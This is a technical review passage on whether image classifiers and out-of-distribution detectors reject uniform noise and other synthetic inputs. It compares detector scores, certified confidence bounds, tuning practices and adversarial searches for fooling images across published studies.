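| Study | Training | Uniform noise | Worst-case uniform noise | Worst-case natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | Ordinary | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Augustin and colleagues | Outlier exposure | 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
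| Augustin and colleagues | Adversarial, larger alterations | 0.882 | 0.433 | 0.325–0.500 |
| Augustin and colleagues | RATIO, larger alterations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866–0.979 |
| Meinke and colleagues | Ordinary | 0.993 | 0.749 | 0.000–0.005 |
| Meinke and colleagues | Outlier exposure | 0.996 | 0.846 | 0.002–0.018 |
| Meinke and colleagues | ProoD | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.580–0.679 |

The 2020 paper labels the natural image sets in its worst-case results with the names of small-image datasets. This is probably a mistake, since its results for unaltered inputs list flowers, food, aircraft and cars. Uniform noise has the same label in both sets of results.

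With the larger limit, the ordinary network went from almost perfect separation to ranking altered noise above almost every photograph. With the smaller limit, the ordinary network's AUROC fell only to 0.749 on noise but almost to zero on natural images. Uniform noise may be harder to alter effectively because neighbouring values already differ by a third of the full range on average, so a change of 0.01 hardly affects the local pattern. The networks and search methods also differed between the studies, so the size of the limit may not explain the whole gap.

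The search can miss some altered images that receive high confidence, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists, and the true worst-case AUROC can be lower than the reported one. ProoD, the method Meinke and colleagues propose, addresses this by adding a small second network that estimates $p(i \mid x)$ and combining this estimate with the classifier's output through the formula given above for outlier exposure.

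To calculate a guarantee, the program starts with the lowest and highest allowed value of every pixel channel. It then works out the lowest and highest possible value at each layer of the second network, ending with an upper limit $p_{\max}$ on the ID probability. For nine classes, confidence anywhere within the allowed changes is at most

$$\tfrac{8}{9}\,p_{\max} + \tfrac{1}{9}$$

A limit of 0.2 on the ID probability, for example, guarantees a confidence of at most 0.29.

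For uniform noise, these guarantees put ProoD's worst-case AUROC at 0.797 or higher, while the search only lowered it to 0.952, so the true value lies between the two. For flowers, aircraft and cars, the gap between the guarantee and the search result was only 0.005. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger search could reduce the high worst-case results on uniform noise, so the figures of 0.749 and 0.846 for the other two networks may also be too high.

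### How much independent evidence there is

The evidence suggests that ResNet-50 networks with nine outputs can separate unaltered uniform noise from in-distribution images after ordinary training or outlier exposure, but it comes from very few networks. The 2021 and 2022 studies probably tested the same trained networks, since both report accuracies of 96.34% after ordinary training and 97.10% after outlier exposure, and their AUROCs on uniform noise agree after rounding. If so, the three studies include only two independent networks with ordinary training.

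Even if both of these networks passed at the usual threshold, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among similar training runs would be 78%. Meinke and colleagues repeated their training five times to measure variation between runs, but only on CIFAR-10.

The results date from 2020 to 2022 and cover a single architecture, so they are weak evidence about vision transformers or newer training methods. They also come from networks trained directly on the nine classes, so they are not a reliable guide to a "dog" output built from a 1,000-class network. In that case, the choice of grouping rule alone can change the probability of "dog" on noise from 11% to 58%.

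## Results for detectors on the full ImageNet task

On the full 1,000-class task, whether a detector rejects uniform noise depends on the combination of score and network. The clearest example is a pair of vision transformers of the same size, both trained only on ImageNet. With a score called ViM, the first accepts 94.8% of uniform noise and the second accepts none. With another score, Mahalanobis distance, the first passes the noise test and the second accepts 99.5%.

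### What each score measures

Three common scores use only the logits. They are confidence, the maximum logit and energy:

$$S_{\text{conf}} = \max_k p_k \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Energy is close to the largest logit when one class dominates. When all 1,000 logits are equal, it exceeds them by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. The logarithm of the confidence is the maximum logit minus the energy, so confidence depends only on the gap between the two. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the maximum is 4, the energy is 4.07 and the confidence is 0.94. Subtracting 8 from every logit lowers the maximum to −4 and the energy to −3.93 but leaves the confidence at 0.94.

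If a network gives noise images low logits for every class, the maximum logit and energy can reject images that confidence would accept, but if the logits are all fairly high, energy can accept images whose confidence is near the minimum.

Other scores compare an image's feature vector $f$ with the feature vectors of the training photographs. Mahalanobis distance uses the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around their class means:

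$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix scales each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 1. The minus sign makes the score high for images close to a class. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, corrects for how unusual the image is overall. Before applying the minus sign, it subtracts the squared distance to the mean of all training photographs, measured with their overall covariance.

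Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores the length of the feature vector:

$$S_{\text{cos}} = \max_c \frac{\mu_c \cdot f}{\lVert \mu_c \rVert\,\lVert f \rVert}$$

ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both features and logits. It first shifts the features so that the origin is a point where the logits are zero. It then finds the directions in which the training features are largest, keeping 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions for a ResNet-50. The part of an image's feature vector outside these directions is the residual $r$. ViM turns the length of the residual into an extra logit, $z_0 = \alpha \lVert r \rVert$, where $\alpha$ makes the average extra logit on training photographs equal to their average maximum logit. The score is minus the softmax probability of this extra class:

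$$S_{\text{ViM}} = -\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This ranks images in the same order as energy minus $z_0$. A large residual lowers the score and high logits raise it.

### The NINCO unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 trained ImageNet classifiers on 17 unit tests, each with 400 generated images and a 10% limit on FPR95. The images include noise, plain colours, stripes and blobs.

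Their main results include Rademacher noise, in which every value is 0 or 1, but not uniform noise. The next table gives the percentage of Rademacher images that each of three networks accepted. ConvNeXt is a recent type of convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about 21,800 classes. "Pretrained" means the network was trained on ImageNet-21K before the usual 1,000 classes.

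| Network | Confidence | Cosine | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K responds differently to noise and photographs, since two of the scores separate them at this threshold. The other two scores, computed from the same network, accept every noise image.

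A detector that rejects noise can still fail on even simpler images. With ViM, the pretrained ViT accepts 100% of white images and 46% of grey ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider such failures worrying because a broken or covered camera could produce these images.

ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each fail several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, while cosine similarity does so on only seven. These counts cover all 17 types of test, so they do not show how many networks accept uniform noise.

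### Results for uniform noise

The full results also include uniform noise. The table below lists the percentages, truncated to whole numbers, accepted by four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The two ConvNeXts differ in size, BiT-M is a large ResNet, and EfficientNetV2-M belongs to a family designed for efficient training.

| Network | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | Cosine |
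|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0 | 24 | 38 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BiT-M | 48 | 35 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ConvNeXt-T rejects nearly all the noise when confidence is the score but accepts over a third of it when energy is the score, which suggests that it gives noise fairly high logits for many classes at once. BiT-M accepts less noise with energy than with confidence. Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which did badly on Rademacher noise with the plain ConvNeXt, reject all the uniform noise with BiT-M.

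ReAct limits every feature to a maximum value before computing the energy score. Bitterwolf and colleagues set the limit so that it changed 1% of the feature values from the training photographs. With EfficientNetV2-M, this raised the share of uniform noise accepted from 1.5% to about 98%. This may be because the limit lowers the energy of photographs, which have some very large features, more than the energy of noise, but the acceptance rates alone cannot confirm this.

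The two vision transformers mentioned at the start are ViT-B and DeiT3-B, which uses a newer training recipe. Both have 87 million parameters and take images of 384 by 384 pixels, which they divide into patches of 16 by 16. They were trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

| Network | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.0 | Below 10 | 94.8 |
| DeiT3-B | At most 7.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 |

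Because the networks are similar in size and training data, the training recipe is the most likely cause of the reversal. Pretraining can also remove a failure. A ViT-B with the same input size, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepts at most 5% of uniform noise with ViM. However, each result comes from a single trained network, so the results don't show how much another run of the same recipe would differ.

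### Different noises give different answers

Results on one kind of noise do not reliably predict results on another, even when both consist of independent pixels. With Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained ConvNeXt-B accepts 0.2% of uniform noise and 0.8% of Gaussian noise but 42.5% of Rademacher noise, which has the most contrast. With ViM, the ViT-B without pretraining shows the opposite pattern, accepting 94.8% of uniform noise, 74.5% of Gaussian noise and 12.2% of Rademacher noise.

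Photographs with shuffled pixels can be easier to reject than uniform noise. With Mahalanobis distance, DeiT3-B accepts 99.5% of uniform noise images but only 6.8% of shuffled photographs. One might expect the shuffled photographs to be harder to reject, because they keep the colours of real photographs.

The 10% limit also divides some very similar results. An EfficientNet-B7 pretrained on a much larger set of photographs passes with energy, accepting 9.5% of uniform noise, and fails with ViM, accepting just over 10%. On Rademacher noise, the same network accepts 43% with energy and 1.5% with ViM, so the choice of detector would depend on which noise was tested.

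Resizing also makes it harder to compare networks with different input sizes, because it changes the stored noise images by different amounts. This matters less for ViT-B and DeiT3-B, which have the same input size.

### How a distance score can rank noise above photographs

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from a class mean. Noise can be closer to the mean than most photographs are, because photographs vary widely around their class means.

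Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, dog and bird. The dog photographs are centred on (−1, 0) and the bird photographs on (1, 0). Within each class, both features vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier labels an image by the sign of its first feature and is right 84% of the time. Now suppose every noise image has features (0, 0), the centre of the training data.

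The noise is at a squared distance of 1 from both class means, so its score is −1. A dog photograph at (−1, 2) is at a squared distance of 4 from the dog mean and scores −4, although it is clearly on the dog side. About 52% of photographs score lower than the noise, so a detector that accepts 95% of photographs accepts every noise image. A detector that uses confidence instead rejects the noise, because the noise lies exactly on the boundary between the classes and receives 0.5, the lowest possible confidence with two classes.

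More features make the problem worse. Suppose a detector uses eight more features that vary between photographs in the same way but do not help to tell dogs from birds, and noise has the average value of each. The average squared distance from a photograph to its own class mean then rises from 2 to 10, while the distance for noise stays at 1. As a result, more than 99.9% of photographs score lower than noise.

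The same arithmetic holds for real networks. If $\Sigma$ can be inverted, the average squared distance from a training photograph to its own class mean is exactly the number of features, whatever the shape of the distribution:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f_i-\mu_{y_i}) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$$

Here $y_i$ is the class of photograph $i$ and $d$ is the number of features, which is 768 for ViT-B and 2,048 for ResNet-50. If the squared distance for noise is far below $d$, the noise is closer to a class mean than a typical training photograph is to its own class mean.

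Relative Mahalanobis distance detects the noise in the two-feature example. The first feature has an overall variance of 2, so a photograph at a class mean has a squared distance of 0.5 from the overall centre and scores 0.5. Noise at the centre still scores −1, which is now lower than the scores of about 99.9% of photographs. But relative Mahalanobis distance also accepts 84.2% of uniform noise with DeiT3-B. Noise at the centre could explain this only if one of the thousand class means lies near the centre. Otherwise, the noise must be close to a class mean elsewhere in the feature space.

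ViM can fail in a similar way when the network responds weakly, rating a noise image as more typical than a clear photograph. Suppose the noise is at ViM's origin, so that all 1,000 logits and the residual are zero. The classifier's confidence is then 0.001, but the ViM score is −1/1,001, or about −0.001, which is almost the highest possible. A photograph whose maximum logit equals its extra logit, as it does on average in training, scores about −0.5 if the other classes contribute little. To match the noise, a photograph's energy must exceed its extra logit by 6.9.

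These examples show that the failures are possible, but they don't show where noise lies in any particular network's feature space. To find out, the tester needs the network's features for noise images, especially their distances to the class means and the length of their ViM residual.

### One architecture with 56 kinds of training

The NINCO results compare networks that differ in architecture, size and training data. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and the same training photographs (ImageNet) but were trained in different ways. One network had the original training. The others used methods such as altered photographs, adversarial training, contrastive learning (which teaches a network which images belong together) and newer recipes for higher accuracy.

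The researchers grouped their eight OOD datasets into four categories, one of which contains the synthetic images from the NINCO unit tests. Results varied more between networks and detectors in this category than on OOD photographs that closely resemble the trained classes. This supports the idea that training affects responses to generated images even when the architecture stays the same. The category pools all the synthetic image types, so its results are not for uniform noise alone.

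Higher accuracy did not reliably improve detection. Up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. The same pattern appeared in all four categories, including the synthetic one.

Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine two photographs into one training image. These methods can compress the features and narrow the range of maximum logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. Detectors that use the network's outputs declined more than those that use distances or other feature statistics. A noise result for the original ResNet-50 may therefore not apply to a more accurate ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe.

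### Synthetic tests on industrial photographs

The ICONIC-444 tests reverse much of the ranking from NINCO. Krumpl and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs of food in four tasks, which range from seven classes of almond to 324 classes of food. For each task, they trained a small ResNet and a small transformer with three random seeds each, for a total of 24 networks. They then tested 22 detectors on 500 images of each of 25 synthetic types.

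The table gives average results over the 24 networks. FPR99 is like FPR95 but uses a threshold that accepts 99% of the food photographs, since a factory could rarely afford to reject 5% of its good products. GRAM, the first detector listed, multiplies pairs of features in several layers and compares the products with their values on training photographs.

| Detector | FPR95 (%) | Standard deviation of FPR95 | FPR99 (%) | AUROC |
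|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.999 |
| ViM | 14.1 | 17.7 | 23.9 | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis | 23.7 | 33.0 | 32.5 | 0.897 |
| Energy | 53.8 | 30.4 | 68.9 | 0.693 |
| Maximum logit | 54.2 | 30.3 | 69.3 | 0.691 |
| Confidence | 62.4 | 20.7 | 79.7 | 0.777 |
| RankFeat | 93.8 | 7.3 | 97.2 | 0.361 |

ViM and Mahalanobis distance do much better here than confidence. The researchers say feature-based scores do well because the controlled photographs show single objects on a plain blue background. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was 3.67 in the 324-class task and 1.31 for ImageNet. The networks differed too, so the photographs may not be the only cause. The standard deviation for Mahalanobis distance is larger than its mean, which suggests that the method worked well with many networks and failed badly with a few.

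These figures also pool all the synthetic types, and uniform noise makes up only 4% of the images. A pooled rate of 62.4% for confidence is compatible with accepting all the uniform noise or none of it. Only a very low or very high pooled rate tightly limits the possible rate for a single type. GRAM's average rate was 0.44%, so even if all its errors were on uniform noise, it accepted at most 11% of that noise on average.

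One of the synthetic types, photographs from the trained classes with their colour channels swapped, is also questionable as OOD data. A photograph of an almond still shows an almond after the swap, so under the strict definition these images are ID, and a detector that accepts them may be right.

### The same score on a different task

ICONIC-444 also shows that a good result on ImageNet may not carry over to another set of classes. At an input size of 224 by 224, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K accepted at most 7% of any NINCO unit test with confidence as its score. A closely related ViT-B, adapted to the seven almond classes, accepted 86% of the pooled synthetic images with the same score. Having fewer classes may have contributed, since high confidence can be easier to reach with seven classes than with 1,000. The photographs, training and synthetic images also changed, so the comparison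 can't separate these causes.

The contrast is even larger for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by measuring its similarity to a written description of each class. A score called MCM applies softmax to these similarities and takes the largest result. On ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the smaller of their two CLIP networks failed one of 17 unit tests with MCM and 15 without the softmax step.

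On the almond task, a CLIP network of the same type accepted 99.4% of the synthetic images with MCM. Since it rejected only 0.6% of them, it must have accepted at least 85% of the uniform noise. Its AUROC of 0.096 means that synthetic images usually scored higher than almonds. CLIP was also bad at the task itself, with an accuracy of only 34.7% even after the researchers adjusted the descriptions. Its scores on real almonds were probably low, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them would accept almost any image.

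### Deciding what caused a failure

If noise and photographs have the same feature vectors, no score that uses only those features can tell them apart, so the failure is due to the network rather than the score. This is not the case for any of the ImageNet networks with uniform noise results above, because at least one score rejects most of the noise for each network. BiT-M comes closest to a failure of the network's outputs, since confidence, the maximum logit and energy all fail, but its features still separate the noise from photographs.

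If every available score fails to separate noise from photographs for a network, the tester can train a simple classifier to do so from the network's features, then test it on new images of both kinds. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain information that the scores don't capture. The classifier is suitable only for diagnosis, because one trained on a single kind of noise may not recognise other kinds of unfamiliar images.

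Mahalanobis distance and ViM fail several unit tests on most of the ImageNet networks but pass every one with BiT-M and the pretrained EfficientNetV2-M. This pattern points to a general weakness in the two scores, but makes it harder to attribute the failures to the scores alone. RankFeat did badly with nearly all the ICONIC-444 networks, so its failures on synthetic images there probably come more from the score than from any one network. However, the pooled results do not show how it performed on uniform noise.

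ViT-B fails with ViM and DeiT3-B fails with Mahalanobis distance, but neither network fails when the two scores are swapped. The failures therefore depend on the combination of network and score, so a tester who changes the score, retrains the network or moves to a new set of classes has to run the noise test again.

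## When noise has been used for training, tuning or search

A noise test is most informative when the developers did not use noise to train or tune the detector. If they trained the network on noise, or chose its settings based on noise results, a pass may show only that they succeeded in making it reject noise. Searching for noise images that the classifier labels with high confidence raises a different problem, because a detector can reject 10,000 random noise images and still accept one that a search has slightly altered.

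### How ODIN changes the confidence score

ODIN cut FPR95 on uniform noise from 98.2% to 0.1% for a CIFAR-100 network. Liang and colleagues designed it for networks that are already trained, and it changes the confidence score in two steps.

The first step, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a network with the classes dog, cat and truck gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10, 8 and 0, and gives a noise image the logits 3, 0 and 0. With $T = 1$, the photograph scores 0.88 and the noise 0.91, so the noise ranks higher. With $T = 10$, the photograph scores 0.46 and the noise 0.40. A high temperature makes the score depend on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the photograph and 3 for the noise. At $T = 1$, the photograph scores lower because dogs resemble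 cats, which puts the cat logit close to the dog logit.

The second step shifts every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how fast the log of the score changes with each pixel value. ODIN's step raises the log by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 photographs than for most OOD images, so the photographs' scores rose more. A search for worst-case noise takes similar steps, but ODIN takes only one and applies it to every image, including the photographs.

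### Which images set ODIN's parameters

Liang and colleagues chose the temperature $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD dataset. They held out 1,000 images from each, tried ten values of $T$ from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004, and kept the settings with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images, so their results on each kind of noise used settings tuned on that same kind.

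The table gives FPR95 on uniform noise. The last row comes from a network trained on only 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes.

| Network | Training classes | Confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 0.5% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 3.2% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 3.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 80 of CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 48.6% |

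These results are from 2017 and cover small networks for 32-by-32-pixel images, so they are mainly of historical interest. The last row shows that a method tuned on noise can still fail the test.

For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1 on both uniform and Gaussian noise, but 1,000 on all five sets of natural images. The 0.5% on noise and the 17.3% to 49.5% on natural images therefore come from detectors with different settings. A system in use can't switch between these settings, because it doesn't know in advance whether the next image will be noise.

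Liang and colleagues also took settings tuned on one dataset and tested them on the others, using two networks trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 on noise was 0% with most settings and never exceeded 4.5%, even with settings tuned on photographs. The good noise results for these two networks therefore do not depend on tuning with noise. Liang and colleagues did not run the same check on the CIFAR-100 networks, where the difference in temperature suggests that tuning with noise could matter more.

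### Noise as validation data

In the same experiment, the DenseNet had the same FPR95 on four of the five sets of photographs whether its settings were tuned on uniform noise or on the test set itself. On the fifth set, cropped photographs of scenes, tuning on noise raised FPR95 from 8.1% to 13.8%. For the Wide ResNet, it raised FPR95 by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

Uniform noise can therefore be a reasonable choice for tuning, at least for ODIN on CIFAR-10. However, many settings may reject all the noise, which would leave no basis for choosing between them. After tuning on noise, the developer can also no longer present a noise result as a test on unfamiliar input.

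Testing on a different kind of noise doesn't solve this problem. Settings tuned on Gaussian noise gave results identical to those tuned on uniform noise on every test set, for both networks, so a developer who tunes on Gaussian noise has in effect tuned on uniform noise too.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, propose an evaluation with three datasets, called OD-test. Their objection to using only two, one of ID images and one of outliers, is that the outliers in real use may differ from those that the developer had. OD-test works as follows:

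1. Choose the ID dataset and one dataset of validation outliers.
2. Use only these two to fix the complete rule for accepting or rejecting an image, including its threshold.
3. Apply the rule unchanged to outliers from other datasets and measure how often it decides correctly.

Repeating the procedure with different validation outliers shows how much the result depends on them. Shafaei and colleagues found that the methods of the time had low accuracy on large, realistic images, sometimes close to guessing. The safest way to apply their scheme to a noise test is to keep every kind of noise out of the validation data.

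Some methods avoid the problem because they need no outliers for tuning, such as a 2020 version of ODIN that Papadopoulos and colleagues mention. Other methods build noise into the score itself. Huang and colleagues' distance from the noise centre, for example, gives noise a low value by design, so testing it on uniform noise checks little more than how tightly the noise images cluster.

### Training for low confidence on noise

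Noise can also enter during training. Hein and colleagues, whose theorem predicts high confidence far from the training data, proposed two training methods to lower it. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\operatorname{conf}(u_j)$$

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct class $y_i$ of each training photograph $x_i$. The second term, weighted by $\kappa$, is small when the network has low confidence on the outlier images $u_j$. With ten classes, the log of the confidence falls from 0 at a confidence of 1 to −2.30 at the minimum of 0.10, where all classes have equal probability. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities on the outliers.

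CEDA lowers confidence only at the images it samples, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that it needs many samples to cover the whole range of OOD inputs. The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore replaces the last term with the worst case around each outlier:

$$\max_{\lVert v - u_j\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \log\operatorname{conf}(v)$$

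The limit keeps every value in the altered image $v$ within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. As in RATIO, a short search during training finds the altered version, and the network learns to give it low confidence. Hein and colleagues report that this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data without harming accuracy on the original task.

When ACET used smoothed noise images as outliers, its protection carried over only partly to photographs. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports much better results from training ACET on a huge collection of small natural images instead, but gives no separate figure for the improvement.

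Training with photographs as outliers can lower confidence on noise. CEDA with natural outliers reduced the mean confidence of a CIFAR-10 network on uniform noise from 73.2% to 11.9%. On photographs from CIFAR-100, it reduced the mean from 79.0% to 29.0%. Because the added outliers were natural images, the noise result is fair evidence that the training generalised. The same result would be weaker evidence if the network had been trained on smoothed noise.

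Training on noise can also cause a classifier to fail a noise test. In the training method that Lee and Lee replicated, noise images stand in for photographs of rare classes and carry those classes' labels. This would train the classifier to be highly confident on noise.

### Checking a paper or code base

Few papers state outright that a detector has met noise, so the reader has to look for signs of it:

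- A table of parameters with different values for each OOD dataset means that the developers tuned on the test distributions, as in the ODIN appendix.
- Words such as "validation", "held-out" or "hyperparameter" often lead to the description of the tuning images. If the paper names none, the tuning script may show which ones the developers used.
- Calls to a random number generator, such as `torch.rand`, `torch.randn` or `np.random.uniform`, may create noise images. What matters is whether the results reach the training loss, the choice of settings or only the final test.
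- Files of stored averages may contain statistics of noise images if the score compares an image with a reference set.
- Some training recipes erase a random rectangle in each photograph and fill it with random values. The network then sees patches of noise inside images with ordinary labels, which may teach it to ignore noise.

A check for the use of noise should cover any previous training of the network, because a classifier adapted from existing weights may have been trained on noise before the current project began.

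The tester can retune any adjustable settings using only photographs and then repeat the noise test. A large change in FPR95 would show that the original result depended on tuning with noise. Removing the influence of noise in the training data is harder because it requires training a new network.

### Average noise and worst-case noise

A classifier's average confidence on random noise images is a poor guide to the highest confidence it gives to images close to each of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured both for networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The table shows their results for uniform noise, with changes of up to 0.03 to each pixel value. Their own training method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), and CEDA both used natural images as outliers.

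| Training | Mean confidence | Mean certified limit | AUROC | AUROC after search | Certified AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.5% | 100.0% | 0.994 | 0.579 | 0.000 |
| CEDA | 10.0% | 100.0% | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| GOOD | 10.0% | 10.1% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The 100.0% in the first row is a certified limit, which the ordinary network's confidence provably cannot exceed. It does not mean that altered noise raised that confidence from 40.5% to 100%. Since no confidence can exceed 100%, the limit is uninformative. CEDA has the same limit, although the search hardly lowered its AUROC.

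The fall in the ordinary network's AUROC from 0.994 to 0.579 is the evidence that it has a real weakness. For each of 1,000 noise images, the search took up to 500 steps from each of five starting points.

As in the Restricted ImageNet results, the search was less effective when it started from uniform noise than from other images. For the same ordinary network, it lowered AUROC from 0.960 to 0.056 on smoothed noise and from 0.949 to 0.113 on CIFAR-100 photographs. A detector that withstands a search starting from uniform noise may therefore fail when the search starts from other images.

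A weak search can also make a detector look safer than it is. Confidence on OOD images can be completely flat around the starting point, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used several starting points and tried images that had fooled other networks. Without those images, some networks would have seemed much more robust than they were. The researchers warn that their AUROCs after the search may still be too high.

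### How interval bounds limit confidence

A certified limit avoids this uncertainty because it covers every allowed change, including those no search has tried. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer calculation as ProoD, but apply it to the whole classifier instead of a small second network.

Suppose a unit in the first layer doubles one pixel value and subtracts another. For pixel values of 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.7. If each value can change by up to 0.03 in either direction, the result is at most 2 × 0.53 − 0.27 = 0.79 and at least 2 × 0.47 − 0.33 = 0.61. ReLU leaves both limits unchanged because they are positive, and they become the limits on that input to the next layer.

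These limits are always valid but can be much too wide. For example, if a later layer subtracts this result from itself, the true difference is always 0, but the interval calculation treats the two copies as independent and allows a difference of up to 0.79 − 0.61 = 0.18. Such errors build up over the layers, so the limits for ordinary networks are usually useless.

At the end, the program has an upper limit $\Delta_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. The confidence is then at most

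$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-\Delta_{kl}}}$$

where $\Delta_{kk} = 0$. With ten classes, if every other limit is 0.1, the confidence cannot exceed 0.11. Limits of 5 allow a confidence of 0.94, and limits of 20 allow practically 1.

GOOD makes the certified limits on confidence useful by training the network to lower them for altered versions of natural outlier images. The resulting SVHN network was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary one. Its certified limit on uniform noise averaged 10.1%, close to the 10% minimum for ten classes, even though the outliers added in training were not noise.

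On CIFAR-10, the version of GOOD that applies the worst-case loss to all outliers reached a certified AUROC of 0.990 on uniform noise, but its AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.700, compared with 0.843 for ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC to outlier images that contained objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, since lowering confidence on those images also lowers it on real CIFAR-10 photographs. When they applied the worst-case loss to only the easiest 80% of the outliers, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.856.

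### Searching without a limit

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) searched for images without having to stay close to a starting image. The search produced images that people could not recognise but that networks assigned to a chosen class with up to 99.99% confidence. One example was white static that a network labelled "lion". The paper used both gradient ascent, which follows the gradient towards higher confidence, and evolution, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise it.

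Some of their evolved images were regular patterns produced by small formulas. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had a median confidence of 88.11% over the target classes on these images. Others were made by changing pixel values individually and looked like noise. The median for those was only 21.59%, which might suggest that it is hard to make a network confidently misclassify noise-like images.

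In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) show that this result depended on the length of the search. They repeated the pixel search on AlexNet and obtained a similar median, 25.89%, with an average of 8,000 queries (runs of an image through the network) per class. With 50,000 queries, the median was 99.91%.

SPOOF, the search they propose, is simpler. It starts with a black image and sets a random colour channel of a random pixel to a random value. If the probability of the target class rises, the search keeps the change. It needs access only to the class probabilities, not to the network's weights or gradients.

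Gupta and colleagues ran each search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with five random seeds. The newer networks in the comparison, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, are still widely used.

| Network | Search | Queries per class | Median confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pixel evolution | 50,000 | 99.91% | 99.14% | 100% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
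| ResNet-50 | Pixel evolution | 50,000 | 79.51% | 96.44% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 98.02% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | Pixel evolution | 50,000 | 99.49% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 99.61% | 100% | 3.62% |

For ViT-B/16, SPOOF needed only 13,700 queries per class to reach a median confidence of 95%. A class can count as fooled even when the confidence is low. In the short search on AlexNet, 65.4% of classes were fooled, while the median confidence was 25.89%. SPOOF also failed to reach high confidence for some classes. Its mean confidence on ResNet-50 was 79.53%, well below the median.

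SPOOF's images are black with scattered coloured specks, quite unlike uniform noise. When Gupta and colleagues started the search from random pixels instead, the classifiers' confidence rose more slowly, and ResNet-50 was the most resistant. The search could still reach high confidence, so confident errors also exist among images that look like noise.

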